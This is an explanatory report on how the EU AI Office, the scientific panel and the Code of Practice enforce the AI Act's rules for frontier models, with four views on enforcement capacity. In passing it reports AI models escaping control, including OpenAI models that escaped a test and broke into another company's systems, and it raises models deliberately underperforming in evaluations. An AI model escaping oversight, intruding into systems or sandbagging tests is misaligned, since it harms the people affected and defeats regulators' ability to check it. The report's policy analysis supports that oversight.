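# Enforcing the EU's frontier AI rules: the AI Office, the scientific panel and expert influence

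## The EU's rules for advanced AI models and the bodies that apply them

The AI Act is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 and amended it in July 2026. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products and how people use them. The *AI Act* overview from the European Commission, the EU's executive, sorts those uses into four levels of risk, with banned practices such as social scoring at the top. A separate chapter puts duties on the companies that build the models underlying these products. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate and fine those companies.

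The Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office. A scientific panel of 60 outside experts advises the office and can formally warn it about a dangerous model. Many of the 60 are frontier-risk experts, who study how the most capable models could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping human control. Observers disagree about whether binding law keeps these experts influential when the enforcer is small and the companies it supervises are among the richest in the world.

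### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, reproduces the legal definition on its site artificialintelligenceact.eu. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they are released on the market. It sets no numerical threshold, so the Commission added one in guidelines. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, and the total is the usual measure of how much computing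 went into a model.

Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. This is the risk that the capabilities of the most advanced models will cause large-scale harm in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear disasters, AI that escapes human control, the manipulation of people and harm to their fundamental rights.

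*Article 51*, in the European Commission's official consolidated text, gives two ways for a model to enter this class. The model may have "high impact capabilities", which the Commission explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models so far. Or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria in an annex that include the model's size and number of users. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, the scientific panel's formal warning.

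Capabilities are hard to measure and computation is fairly easy to count, so the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This threshold is a hundred times the figure used to identify general-purpose models. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text takes 3.6 × 10^25, well over it.

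The threshold is a proxy, and it is becoming outdated. The Commission estimated some time ago that a training run of that size would cost tens of millions of euros, which is a small sum for a leading AI company in 2026. The Commission is reviewing the threshold and can change it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model has high-impact capabilities or it becomes known that the model will have them. Companies plan the computation for large training runs in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before the model is finished. The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it carries the burden of proof. If the Commission finds the arguments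 too weak, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself once it learns of it. The Commission must also ensure that an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk is public, with allowance for trade secrets.

### What providers must do

Article 53 sets the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. As the European Commission's *Article 53* gives them, the provider must:

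- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

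Providers that release a model openly, with its weights, architecture and usage information, escape the first two. That exception ends where systemic risk begins.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a reprint of the chapter by the compliance firm Prighter, gives the wording of the other three. The provider must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that stem from developing, selling or using the model. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

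Article 55 is broadly worded and does not specify which dangerous abilities to test for, how hard testers should try, or what result should delay a release. Lawyers cannot settle those points alone, and much of what experts can hope to influence is how a word like "adequate" is turned into an actual test protocol.

For now, the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, fills much of that gap. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. Providers may rely on the code to show that they meet their duties, and those that do not follow it must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that most of the leading companies have signed the code, but Meta has not.

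Signing the Code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised European standard. Under the AI Act, a company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with whatever the standard covers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that the Code carries no such presumption. A signatory can therefore still be in breach, and the Commission can disagree with a company that believes it has done everything in the Code.

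### When the rules apply

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect a year before the European Commission could fine providers for breaking them. According to *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter on these models applied from 2 August 2025, but the article on fines for their providers applied only from 2 August 2026, the law's general date of application. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that during that year, providers of the most advanced models already had to notify the Commission and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission could not yet punish providers that failed to do so. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines.

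According to the European Commission, the AI Act applies only from 2 August 2027 to models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. This delay probably matters little for frontier models, because companies replace their leading models within months.

The Digital Omnibus on AI kept these dates but postponed much else. It moved the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. Neither reason applies strongly to general-purpose models, because the Code of Practice already exists and the Commission supervises their providers itself.

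### Who decides and who advises

Only the Commission can make binding decisions about general-purpose models. These include designating a model as posing systemic risk, formally requesting information from a provider, ordering changes and imposing fines. National authorities enforce most other parts of the AI Act but have no such powers over models.

**The AI Office** does the work behind those decisions. It is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, so it lacks the independence of a central bank or a data protection authority. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. The AI Safety unit assesses models with systemic risk, and another unit handles regulation and compliance. The rest work on research, innovation, health and socially useful applications, because the office is also responsible for promoting AI in Europe. The Digital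 Omnibus on AI extended the office's supervision to many AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and to those that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

**The AI Board** consists of representatives of the member states. It coordinates the national authorities and advises on policy. Its opinion carries the most weight when the Commission judges whether a code of practice is adequate. The Commission must then take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, but it makes the judgement itself.

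**The Advisory Forum** gives the Commission and the Board technical expertise and advice from stakeholders. Its members come from industry, start-ups, smaller companies, academia, think tanks and civil society groups. They may represent interests, including those of companies that the law regulates.

Members of **the scientific panel** sit in a personal capacity. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars them from being employed by an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission appointed the first 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel advises the AI Office on which models pose systemic risk and how to evaluate them, and national authorities can also call on it. It can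 issue a qualified alert or ask the Commission to put questions to a provider, but the Commission may decline to act on either.

### How frontier-risk experts gained a place

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. Its rules covered particular uses of AI and were a poor fit for models with no fixed use. Researchers and advocacy groups, including the Future of Life Institute, pressed lawmakers to cover the models as well. According to europeansources.info, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023, and the two reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. ChatGPT appeared a week before the Council adopted its position. It is impossible to say how much of the final chapter is due to the experts and how much to the sudden fame of chatbots, but the experts had arguments ready when politicians looked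 for them. In the last weeks of the talks, France, Germany and Italy opposed them, arguing that such models should be left to self-regulation.

People outside government and industry shaped the detail of the rules through the Code of Practice, which companies now use to show compliance with binding law. The Commission gave the drafting to 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, who worked through comments from more than a thousand participants, including AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of the best-known voices on catastrophic AI risk, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation.

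The third opening is the panel, which lawmakers wrote into the AI Act. Their stated reason, in the European Commission's *Recital 151*, was to support enforcement, in particular the AI Office's monitoring of general-purpose models. Frontier-risk researchers are well represented on the European Commission's published membership list. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has long studied extreme risks from technology at Cambridge. Members include Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the evaluation group Apollo Research, and Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI. Four other members, Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald, were among the 13 people who led the drafting of the Code, so some of the people who wrote the Code now advise the AI Office, which judges companies by it.

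Similar experts in Washington lost influence in 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government, and the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The reporting requirement and the institute both depended on executive action, which a new administration could undo by itself. Removing the European duties or the panel would require an amending law.

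### What counts as expert influence

Expert influence is how much the judgement of frontier-risk experts changes what the regulator asks or decides, or what providers do, so a seat on a panel is not enough by itself. This influence can appear at three points.

Experts' questions may reach providers through the Commission. For example, panel members may want to know how a company tested a model's ability to assist a cyberattack. If the Commission turns that question into a request for information, the company has to deal with one it might have preferred to avoid. Experts' findings may also change a Commission decision, as when the Commission designates a model after a qualified alert or orders a safeguard because an outside evaluation revealed a weakness. Experts' standards may change a provider's conduct even without a Commission decision, as when a company runs an extra test or delays a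 release because the Code calls for it.

By this measure, a meeting counts as influence only if the AI Office or a provider does something differently afterwards. That applies to the special session the panel held on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which models had escaped control.

Companies' conduct is the hardest of the three to interpret. Several leading companies had their own safety policies before the Code existed, so a company that does what the Code says may only be doing what it had already planned. Better evidence would be a change soon after the Code appeared, or a difference between companies that signed it and companies that did not. The documentation that providers submit is confidential, and the panel's opinions are not published where they would reveal trade secrets or affect the EU's strategic interests. Some influence will therefore leave no public trace, and a lack of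 public information from the EU is only weak evidence that the experts have achieved nothing.

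## Four views on whether binding rules need a strong enforcer

Hardly anyone in this debate would call the AI Office large, but people disagree about how much its size matters. The Commission's leadership thinks the law itself will secure most of the compliance and a small team can run it. Several of the MEPs who negotiated the AI Act, along with a number of AI safety organisations, think a regulator that cannot test models has to believe whatever companies tell it. Others worry less about staffing than about the Commission's resolve, and suspect it will back down once a decision becomes politically difficult. Many European companies, together with Meta and the US administration, want light enforcement or a delay. Some people hold two of these views.

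### The law is enough

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, is the main defender of the existing rules. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports an interview on 9 October 2026 in which she said of the safety of very capable models that "we in Europe are well equipped for that", because the AI Act covers a model's whole life cycle. She also pointed to the guidance that the scientific panel's 60 members would give. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), published three days earlier, similarly summarises the EU's position as being that the law is strong because companies must assess and reduce risks or face huge fines, even bans.

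The Commission had already taken this position in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the development of frontier models so that safety research could catch up. A spokesperson replied that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

The argument behind these short statements is stronger than the statements themselves. The Act makes companies do the expensive work of testing and reporting, and they have the engineers and models needed for it. The regulator only has to check their work. Providers also bear the burden of proof when they seek an exemption from the systemic-risk class or choose not to follow the Code of Practice.

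Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, examines the Commission's powers in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, which for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed 9 billion euros. Even if Alphabet put the chance of such a fine at one in twenty, the expected cost would be 450 million euros, probably much more than the cost of extra safety testing.

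A small team can also get a lot done by negotiating. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it demands access to a model or orders changes. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. The company drafts much of the remedy, which saves the regulator work.

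Christoph's precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its risk-management duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases ended in a fine during the first year. Christoph thinks they worked anyway, because platforms that might have treated the law as a formality saw that the Commission was asking questions and would continue to.

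The Commission has also found ways to get information without hiring many inspectors. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that it launched a tool that lets tech workers confidentially report illegal conduct. One engineer's report of a skipped test may save the AI Office months of work. In a parliamentary reply in June 2026, Virkkunen said that most of the AI Safety unit had technical backgrounds and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also helping. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) quotes her as adding that from August, information requests and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory".

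The weak point is the burden of proof, which constrains a company only if the regulator can tell a good proof from a bad one. Suppose a provider tests whether its model can carry out cyberattacks, but gives the model little time and no tools. The model scores badly, so the report looks reassuring. An official who can't rerun the test, or doesn't know what a serious attempt would look like, has little basis for objecting. The expected cost of a fine also falls, because it depends on the chance that someone notices the problem.

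The platform precedent is also less reassuring than it looks because, as Christoph points out, the Digital Services Act team had more staff and years of experience from competition cases. He doesn't mention that much of what platforms do wrong happens in public, where researchers and journalists can see it, while AI companies test their models in private.

Negotiated commitments can also become obsolete. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, told Soares that a provider can claim to have fixed a problem, or to have shut down the model and moved to another. In the second case, the Commission would hold a binding commitment about a model that nobody uses.

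In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Commission also made its praise for the EU's cybersecurity laws conditional, calling them a solid framework "if implemented effectively". Its critics on AI would agree with that statement but ask who will do the implementing.

### Law without capacity

Axel Voss, a German MEP who helped negotiate the AI Act, made this complaint well before the rules for models applied. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), he counted about 30 people at the AI Office working on the Act itself and asked for more than 200 by the end of 2025. He noted that Britain's AI Safety Institute, which had no law to implement, had more than 150 staff.

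Voss argues partly that a bargain has been broken. In the final negotiations of December 2023, Parliament and the member states agreed to put the Commission in charge of enforcing the rules on models, to gather Europe's scarce AI expertise in one strong office. The member states kept their side of the bargain, and no national authority can step in if the Commission doesn't build up that expertise.

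Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP and Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, came to the staffing question through the Code of Practice. In March 2025, while the Code was still in draft, he wrote to Virkkunen with other negotiators of the Act, including Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the member states under the Spanish presidency (Benifei and Artigas, 2025). They insisted that assessing and mitigating systemic risks was mandatory for providers, and asked her to reject any Code that did not reflect this.

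By 2026 Benifei was more worried about whether anyone would check. On 18 May he, Voss and three other MEPs from several political groups wrote to the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not seem to match the scale of its tasks. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) quotes the letter. It also quotes Benifei's reaction in July, after OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into another company's systems: "we learned of it from a corporate blog". In September he told Soares that the AI Office already had the legal powers it needed, up to recalling a dangerous model. He said the Commission must give it the political backing, resources and expertise to use those powers at once.

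On this view, a dangerous ability is often invisible until someone tests for it properly, and the company doing the testing wants a good result. A regulator that cannot test, or at least check the tests, therefore has to rely on whatever the company chose to find, and a binding duty becomes a duty to send in reassuring paperwork. Expert influence suffers too, because even excellent advice from panel members on how to read a company's results rests on numbers the company produced.

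CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, compares AI with aviation in its July 2026 newsletter, *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts"). The EU's standard for large aeroplanes runs to 1,389 pages. Any single failure that could bring down the aircraft must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The EU's aviation safety agency verifies this itself, and its pilots take part in the test flights. AI companies, by contrast, judge their models against thresholds of acceptable risk that they set themselves, with no compulsory independent evaluation.

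The comparison with aviation is fairer about who does the checking than about what they could check. Aircraft engineers have decades of data on how often parts fail, while nobody can yet say with similar confidence how likely a model is to evade human control. Hiring inspectors equivalent to test pilots would help, but they would also have to help develop the tests.

CEPS, a Brussels think tank, makes the case most bluntly in its commentary *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (17 June 2026). It argues that Europe lacks an AI Office that can test models' hacking abilities in-house, without relying on what developers attest. It sees no need for a new law, since the existing text mostly covers the problem. Its main example is Mythos, the Anthropic model that the company at first kept from general release because of its cyber abilities. ENISA spent weeks asking Anthropic for a place in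 the programme that gave selected organisations access. This happened before the Commission could compel access, so it shows how weak the EU's position was then but is weaker evidence about its position since August.

The most specific demands come from an open letter that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to the European Council in November 2026. The MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper joined them, as did researchers including Stuart Russell. Risto Uuk, who heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, summarises the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, especially about how much computing power they used and what their evaluations found. An understated computing figure could keep a model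 out of the systemic-risk class, and a false evaluation result could hide the danger in a model already in it.

They also ask the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed, and argue that all this would benefit European companies. They want the Commission to follow its requests for information with the full range of stronger measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Using these measures depends more on the Commission's will than on its capacity, since it could have a thousand testers and still decline to act.

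This camp is right that someone independent has to be able to check the tests, but it has a harder time showing that this must be an official in Brussels. The AI Office could pick a few claims from each report and test those thoroughly, much as financial auditors check a sample of invoices. The Act also lets it appoint outside experts, including panel members, to carry out evaluations. Christoph warns that there are even fewer people qualified to do this independently than there are officials in the responsible unit, a shortage that hiring more officials in Brussels would not solve by itself.

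No one has shown how many people would be enough. Voss wanted more than 200 across two units by the end of 2025. A Pour Demain report that Christoph cites recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. These are sensible guesses by people who know the subject, but without some account of what another fifty hires would catch, there is no clear point at which to stop asking for more staff.

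CEPS also raises a problem that more regulatory capacity wouldn't solve. Some of the most capable models have open weights, which anyone can download and run. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025, Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but people could still download the weights. Even the best-equipped regulator could find such a model dangerous and have no practical way to recall it. CEPS wants to put duties on the platforms that distribute the files, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which may be a good idea but is a separate measure from building a laboratory.

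### Political will decides

On this view, doubling the AI Office's staff would change little, because the people who make the decisions would still be afraid to act. Most critics who doubt the Commission's willingness to enforce the rules also want it to hire more staff, so the strict version of this argument has to be pieced together from their comments on other topics.

This view starts from the AI Office's lack of independence. The Office's staff can write a convincing case file, but the decision is made by the Commission, which is also responsible for trade and Europe's competitiveness. If the Commission's leaders fear American tariffs or fear that Europe will fall further behind, a better file won't remove that fear. Experts may therefore reach the right finding and have the AI Office accept it without changing the Commission's decision.

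Christoph comes closest to saying this, although he also thinks the AI Office has too few people. "The tools are on the table," he wrote in May 2026, and the question was whether anyone would pick them up. He proposed judging this by the first structured dialogues. Companies will take the law seriously if the dialogues produce binding commitments, but will conclude that the Commission wants to avoid confrontation if they produce vague assurances.

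Others had the same worry that summer. On 9 July CeSIA and six other European organisations, with Benifei, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asking her to enforce the rules diligently. CERNAI, a centre at the University of Pavia whose director signed, says the letter asked for "full use" of the new powers. The request suggests that the signatories doubted the Commission would act without prompting.

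Some history supports their suspicion. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing important parts of the AI Act, and Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement of application* reported that it did so under pressure from the United States, among others. An opinion piece in a partisan outlet, The Conservative's *EU Has Postponed the AI Act* (2025), called the official explanation about missing technical standards a cover for a political choice. However, the postponement did not affect the rules for general-purpose models. If the Commission had wanted to spare American AI companies, it would presumably have started with those rules, since they apply to the companies most directly.

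The EU's other digital laws are a second source of evidence. The Digital Markets Act, which the Commission also enforces, is meant to stop the largest tech companies from closing off markets. On 22 July 2026 a group of European entrepreneurs, investors and organisations told von der Leyen, in *Finish the job. Enforce the Digital Markets Act*, that the promise to enforce that law was "still largely unkept". The signatories have a commercial interest in tougher enforcement against their larger rivals, though they may still be right. An earlier appeal, *An Open Letter on the Urgent Need to Regulate Digital Technologies*, urged the EU to stand up to "overt threats" against its digital laws and named the AI Act among them.

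Yet the same summer produced strong evidence that the Commission was not afraid to fine American companies. On 31 July, McNeil reported for the Associated Press that the EU had fined big technology companies billions of euros within the previous week, and that recent antitrust fines had annoyed President Trump. The Commission may still be more cautious with AI, where it wants European companies to have the newest models.

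In September the Commission joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). This is only mild evidence that the Commission is willing to act, because signing a joint statement is much easier than recalling a company's model.

This view is hard to disprove, because its supporters can take an absence of fines as proof that the Commission lacks will, and dismiss any fine as too small or the case as too easy. Will and capacity are also hard to separate from outside. A company facing a fine of several billion euros will go to court, so a Commission with weak technical evidence has a good legal reason to hold back, and an observer who sees only the delay can't tell whether it comes from prudence or fear. More and better staff would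 remove one excuse for delay, which is a reason to hire them even if will turns out to be the real obstacle.

### Restraint is right

Advocates of restraint think the other camps have the wrong goal. On 3 July 2025, a month before the model rules applied, the heads of nearly 50 large European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the AI Act, including rules for general-purpose models. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports their warning that unclear and overlapping regulation could threaten the EU's competitiveness in AI. The companies included the chip-equipment maker ASML, the aircraft manufacturer Airbus and the French AI model developer Mistral, according to OODA Loop's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules*.

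Meta objected on more legal grounds when it refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. The US administration objects to the whole approach. In Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration was still arguing against guardrails at a summit in September 2026. Virkkunen replied there that the United States was arriving at the same protections through its courts and state laws.

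The most recent European statement is The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter of 15 October from 59 leaders in science, technology and business. Its first chapter is titled "Simplification over Suffocation". The signatories accept that Europe must always protect human safety and fundamental rights, but think it has buried its innovators in bureaucracy. They call the 2026 amendments to the EU's digital laws a welcome start and want further binding simplification.

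The strongest version of the argument against strict enforcement is that its drawbacks are immediate, while the harm it would prevent is uncertain. Companies would delay launches in Europe, investors would go elsewhere, and European businesses would work with older models than their competitors. Vague duties make this worse, since even following the Code doesn't guarantee compliance. A careful company might wait to see how the first cases go before launching anything in the EU.

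Another objection is that frontier-risk researchers, who are only one group among many studying AI, may overestimate the dangers they have spent their careers on. Giving them a permanent seat by law could turn their views into regulation and make it harder for other researchers to be heard.

The experts do disagree. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that in November 2025 more than 70 AI scientists asked von der Leyen to retract her statement that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, and accused her of promoting "AI hype". Progress since then has supported her forecast more than her critics' view. By June 2026 CEPS could cite a finding by the British government's AI Security Institute that an early version of Mythos completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70 percent of the time. But the scientists also asked the Commission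 to evaluate companies' marketing claims and look for impartial evidence, which requires people who can test models. Sceptics of frontier risk and frontier-risk experts agree on this point, so their disagreement is a poor argument for a weak regulator.

CeSIA makes three replies to the economic argument. The Act's systemic-risk duties apply to a handful of frontier providers, not to ordinary users, so they can hardly slow the adoption of AI. The Act didn't exist when ChatGPT appeared, so it can't explain why no European company built such a product first. It also applies to every provider that sells in Europe, wherever the provider is based. These replies are strong against the claim that the model rules caused Europe's lag, but weaker against the fear that strict enforcement could cause new delays, because there was no enforcement to learn from before August 2026.

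The demands of European business also only loosely support the argument for restraint towards frontier models. Most of The54's letter is about money, data, talent and company law. Its signatories want more AI investment in the EU's 2028–2034 budget and a single set of company rules across the member states. The Commission could grant all of these requests and still investigate OpenAI. Mistral signed the Code even though it did not get the two-year pause it had asked for.

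The fear of losing access to models deserves more weight than CeSIA gives it, but it isn't a clear reason for lenient enforcement. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to take Mythos and a more restricted related model, Fable 5, offline worldwide. European users lost two leading models before Brussels had the power to fine anyone, and CEPS points out that Europe had no say in the decision. Lenient enforcement might persuade a hesitant company to launch a model sooner, but it doesn't protect Europe against an order like that one.

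### Where the views part

Much of the quarrel would shrink if people agreed on six questions of fact and law.

The most basic question is how far the Commission's powers reach. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less sure. He describes the AI Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market, and sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from a company's laboratory. If Gori's doubts prove right, neither more staff nor more courage would help in some of the cases that frighten experts most.

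People also disagree about the AI Office's competence, which depends on more than headcount. Forty people who can expose a misleading evaluation could be more useful than two hundred who process documents. Virkkunen cites her staff's technical backgrounds, while CEPS asks whether they can test a model themselves.

The scientific panel's leverage is harder to judge from what the camps say, because they want different things from it. Virkkunen counts its members' advice among Europe's means of dealing with rogue AI. Capacity critics would like some of the members to test models. But the Commission may decline to act on a qualified alert, so the panel's influence depends on whether the Commission would face any consequences for refusing.

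A small enforcer may be enough if companies that have not yet faced a sanction test thoroughly and report promptly because the law requires it. Benifei doesn't expect them to do so without dissuasive fines, and at least one case supports him. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required on an incident in May 2026. One missing report doesn't establish a pattern, but it shows that even a company that has signed the Code can fail to meet a legal duty.

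The Commission's willingness to enforce the Act should become easier to judge with time. Uuk, who wants active enforcement, called an early set of transparency requests a necessary first step and said that information requests alone were not enough to enforce the Act. He is surely right, because a company can answer letters indefinitely. The test is whether unsatisfactory answers lead to an evaluation, a binding commitment or a fine.

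Finally, law may add less to expertise than lawyers suppose. Voss brought up the British institute to shame the Commission, but his comparison also supports this view, because Britain had built up a larger body of specialists than the EU without any law for them to enforce. Such a body may achieve much by itself if it can get access to models and persuade companies to fix what it finds. But if companies listen only when the findings are convenient, the experts need the backing of somebody with legal powers.

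## What the Commission can do to a model provider

The European Commission can question a model provider, test its model, order it to change or withdraw the model, and fine it. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended AI Act, sets out these powers in a few short articles. The powers are strong against a company that refuses to cooperate, but much weaker against one that answers every request and tests its models badly, because the Commission then has to prove that the testing was bad.

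The AI Office plans to try informal talks with companies before using its formal powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these talks, called technical compliance dialogues, as "a first tool of choice". The Office has held them since August 2025 and expected to hold more once its formal powers began. It may use those powers where talking isn't enough. A company's promises in these talks have no legal force by themselves.

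### Monitoring, complaints and whistleblowers

Under Article 89, the AI Office may take whatever action it needs to monitor providers, including checking whether signatories follow the Code of Practice. It can do this without suspecting a provider of breaking the rules. Officials can read a company's published test results, or buy ordinary access to a model and test it. The company has nothing to contest at this stage, because the Office hasn't demanded anything from it.

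Article 89 also gives a right of complaint to downstream providers, which are companies that build their own AI systems on somebody else's model. The complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why the complainant believes the model's provider has broken them. The Commission published the form and address on 31 July 2026 in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The channel covers all the duties in Articles 53 to 55, so a start-up could report missing documentation or a failure to assess systemic risks.

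The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a complaint and doesn't oblige it to open a case. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluating models and fining their providers, requires the Commission to let the complainant comment before it closes a case without a fine.

Few companies are likely to complain. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that complainants must give their names, and that the accused company can see the file when it defends itself. The Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file. A start-up that complained would be openly accusing the supplier its product depends on. The start-up also sees only what that supplier sends it, so it will notice a missing manual more easily than a badly run test for biological risks.

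Members of the public have no equivalent right. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* accepts complaints about AI systems, but not about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. An academic who finds a dangerous ability in a model can't lodge a formal complaint about it unless she builds products on that model. She can write to the AI Office, or try to interest the scientific panel, which can issue a qualified alert.

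The whistleblower tool is the only anonymous route, and probably the most useful one for frontier risks, because insiders can see how a company runs its tests. According to PPC Land, people with a professional connection to a provider can report in any EU language and answer officials' follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects people who report breaches of the Act, though an engineer in California would probably trust anonymity more than that legal protection.

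National authorities can also ask the Commission to act. If an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the model the system uses, the AI Office must respond within 30 days with the information it considers relevant. The main duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so authorities will have little reason to use this power before then.

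### Requests for information

The Commission can formally request information from a provider without suspecting a breach. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it may demand the documentation that providers must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may send the reply, but the provider remains responsible for its contents.

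The AI Office may also open a structured dialogue before it requests information, but it doesn't have to, so a company can't insist on one to gain time.

A provider can object that the Commission doesn't need a particular item to assess compliance. It can also ask for more time if it does so before the deadline and gives good reasons. The Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation. A provider can identify its business secrets to stop the Commission from passing them on, but secrecy doesn't entitle it to withhold them from the Commission.

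Christoph notes that the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in companies that sign the Code of Practice, while companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detailed answers.

How much the Commission learns will depend on how specific its questions are. If officials ask for everything a company has on cyber risks, they may get thousands of pages and no idea where to look. A specialist can check the answers if officials instead ask how many hours the testers spent, which tools they gave the model and whether it ever seemed to underperform on purpose. Writing such questions takes expertise, and this is the easiest place for outside experts to affect a case.

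### Evaluations of a model

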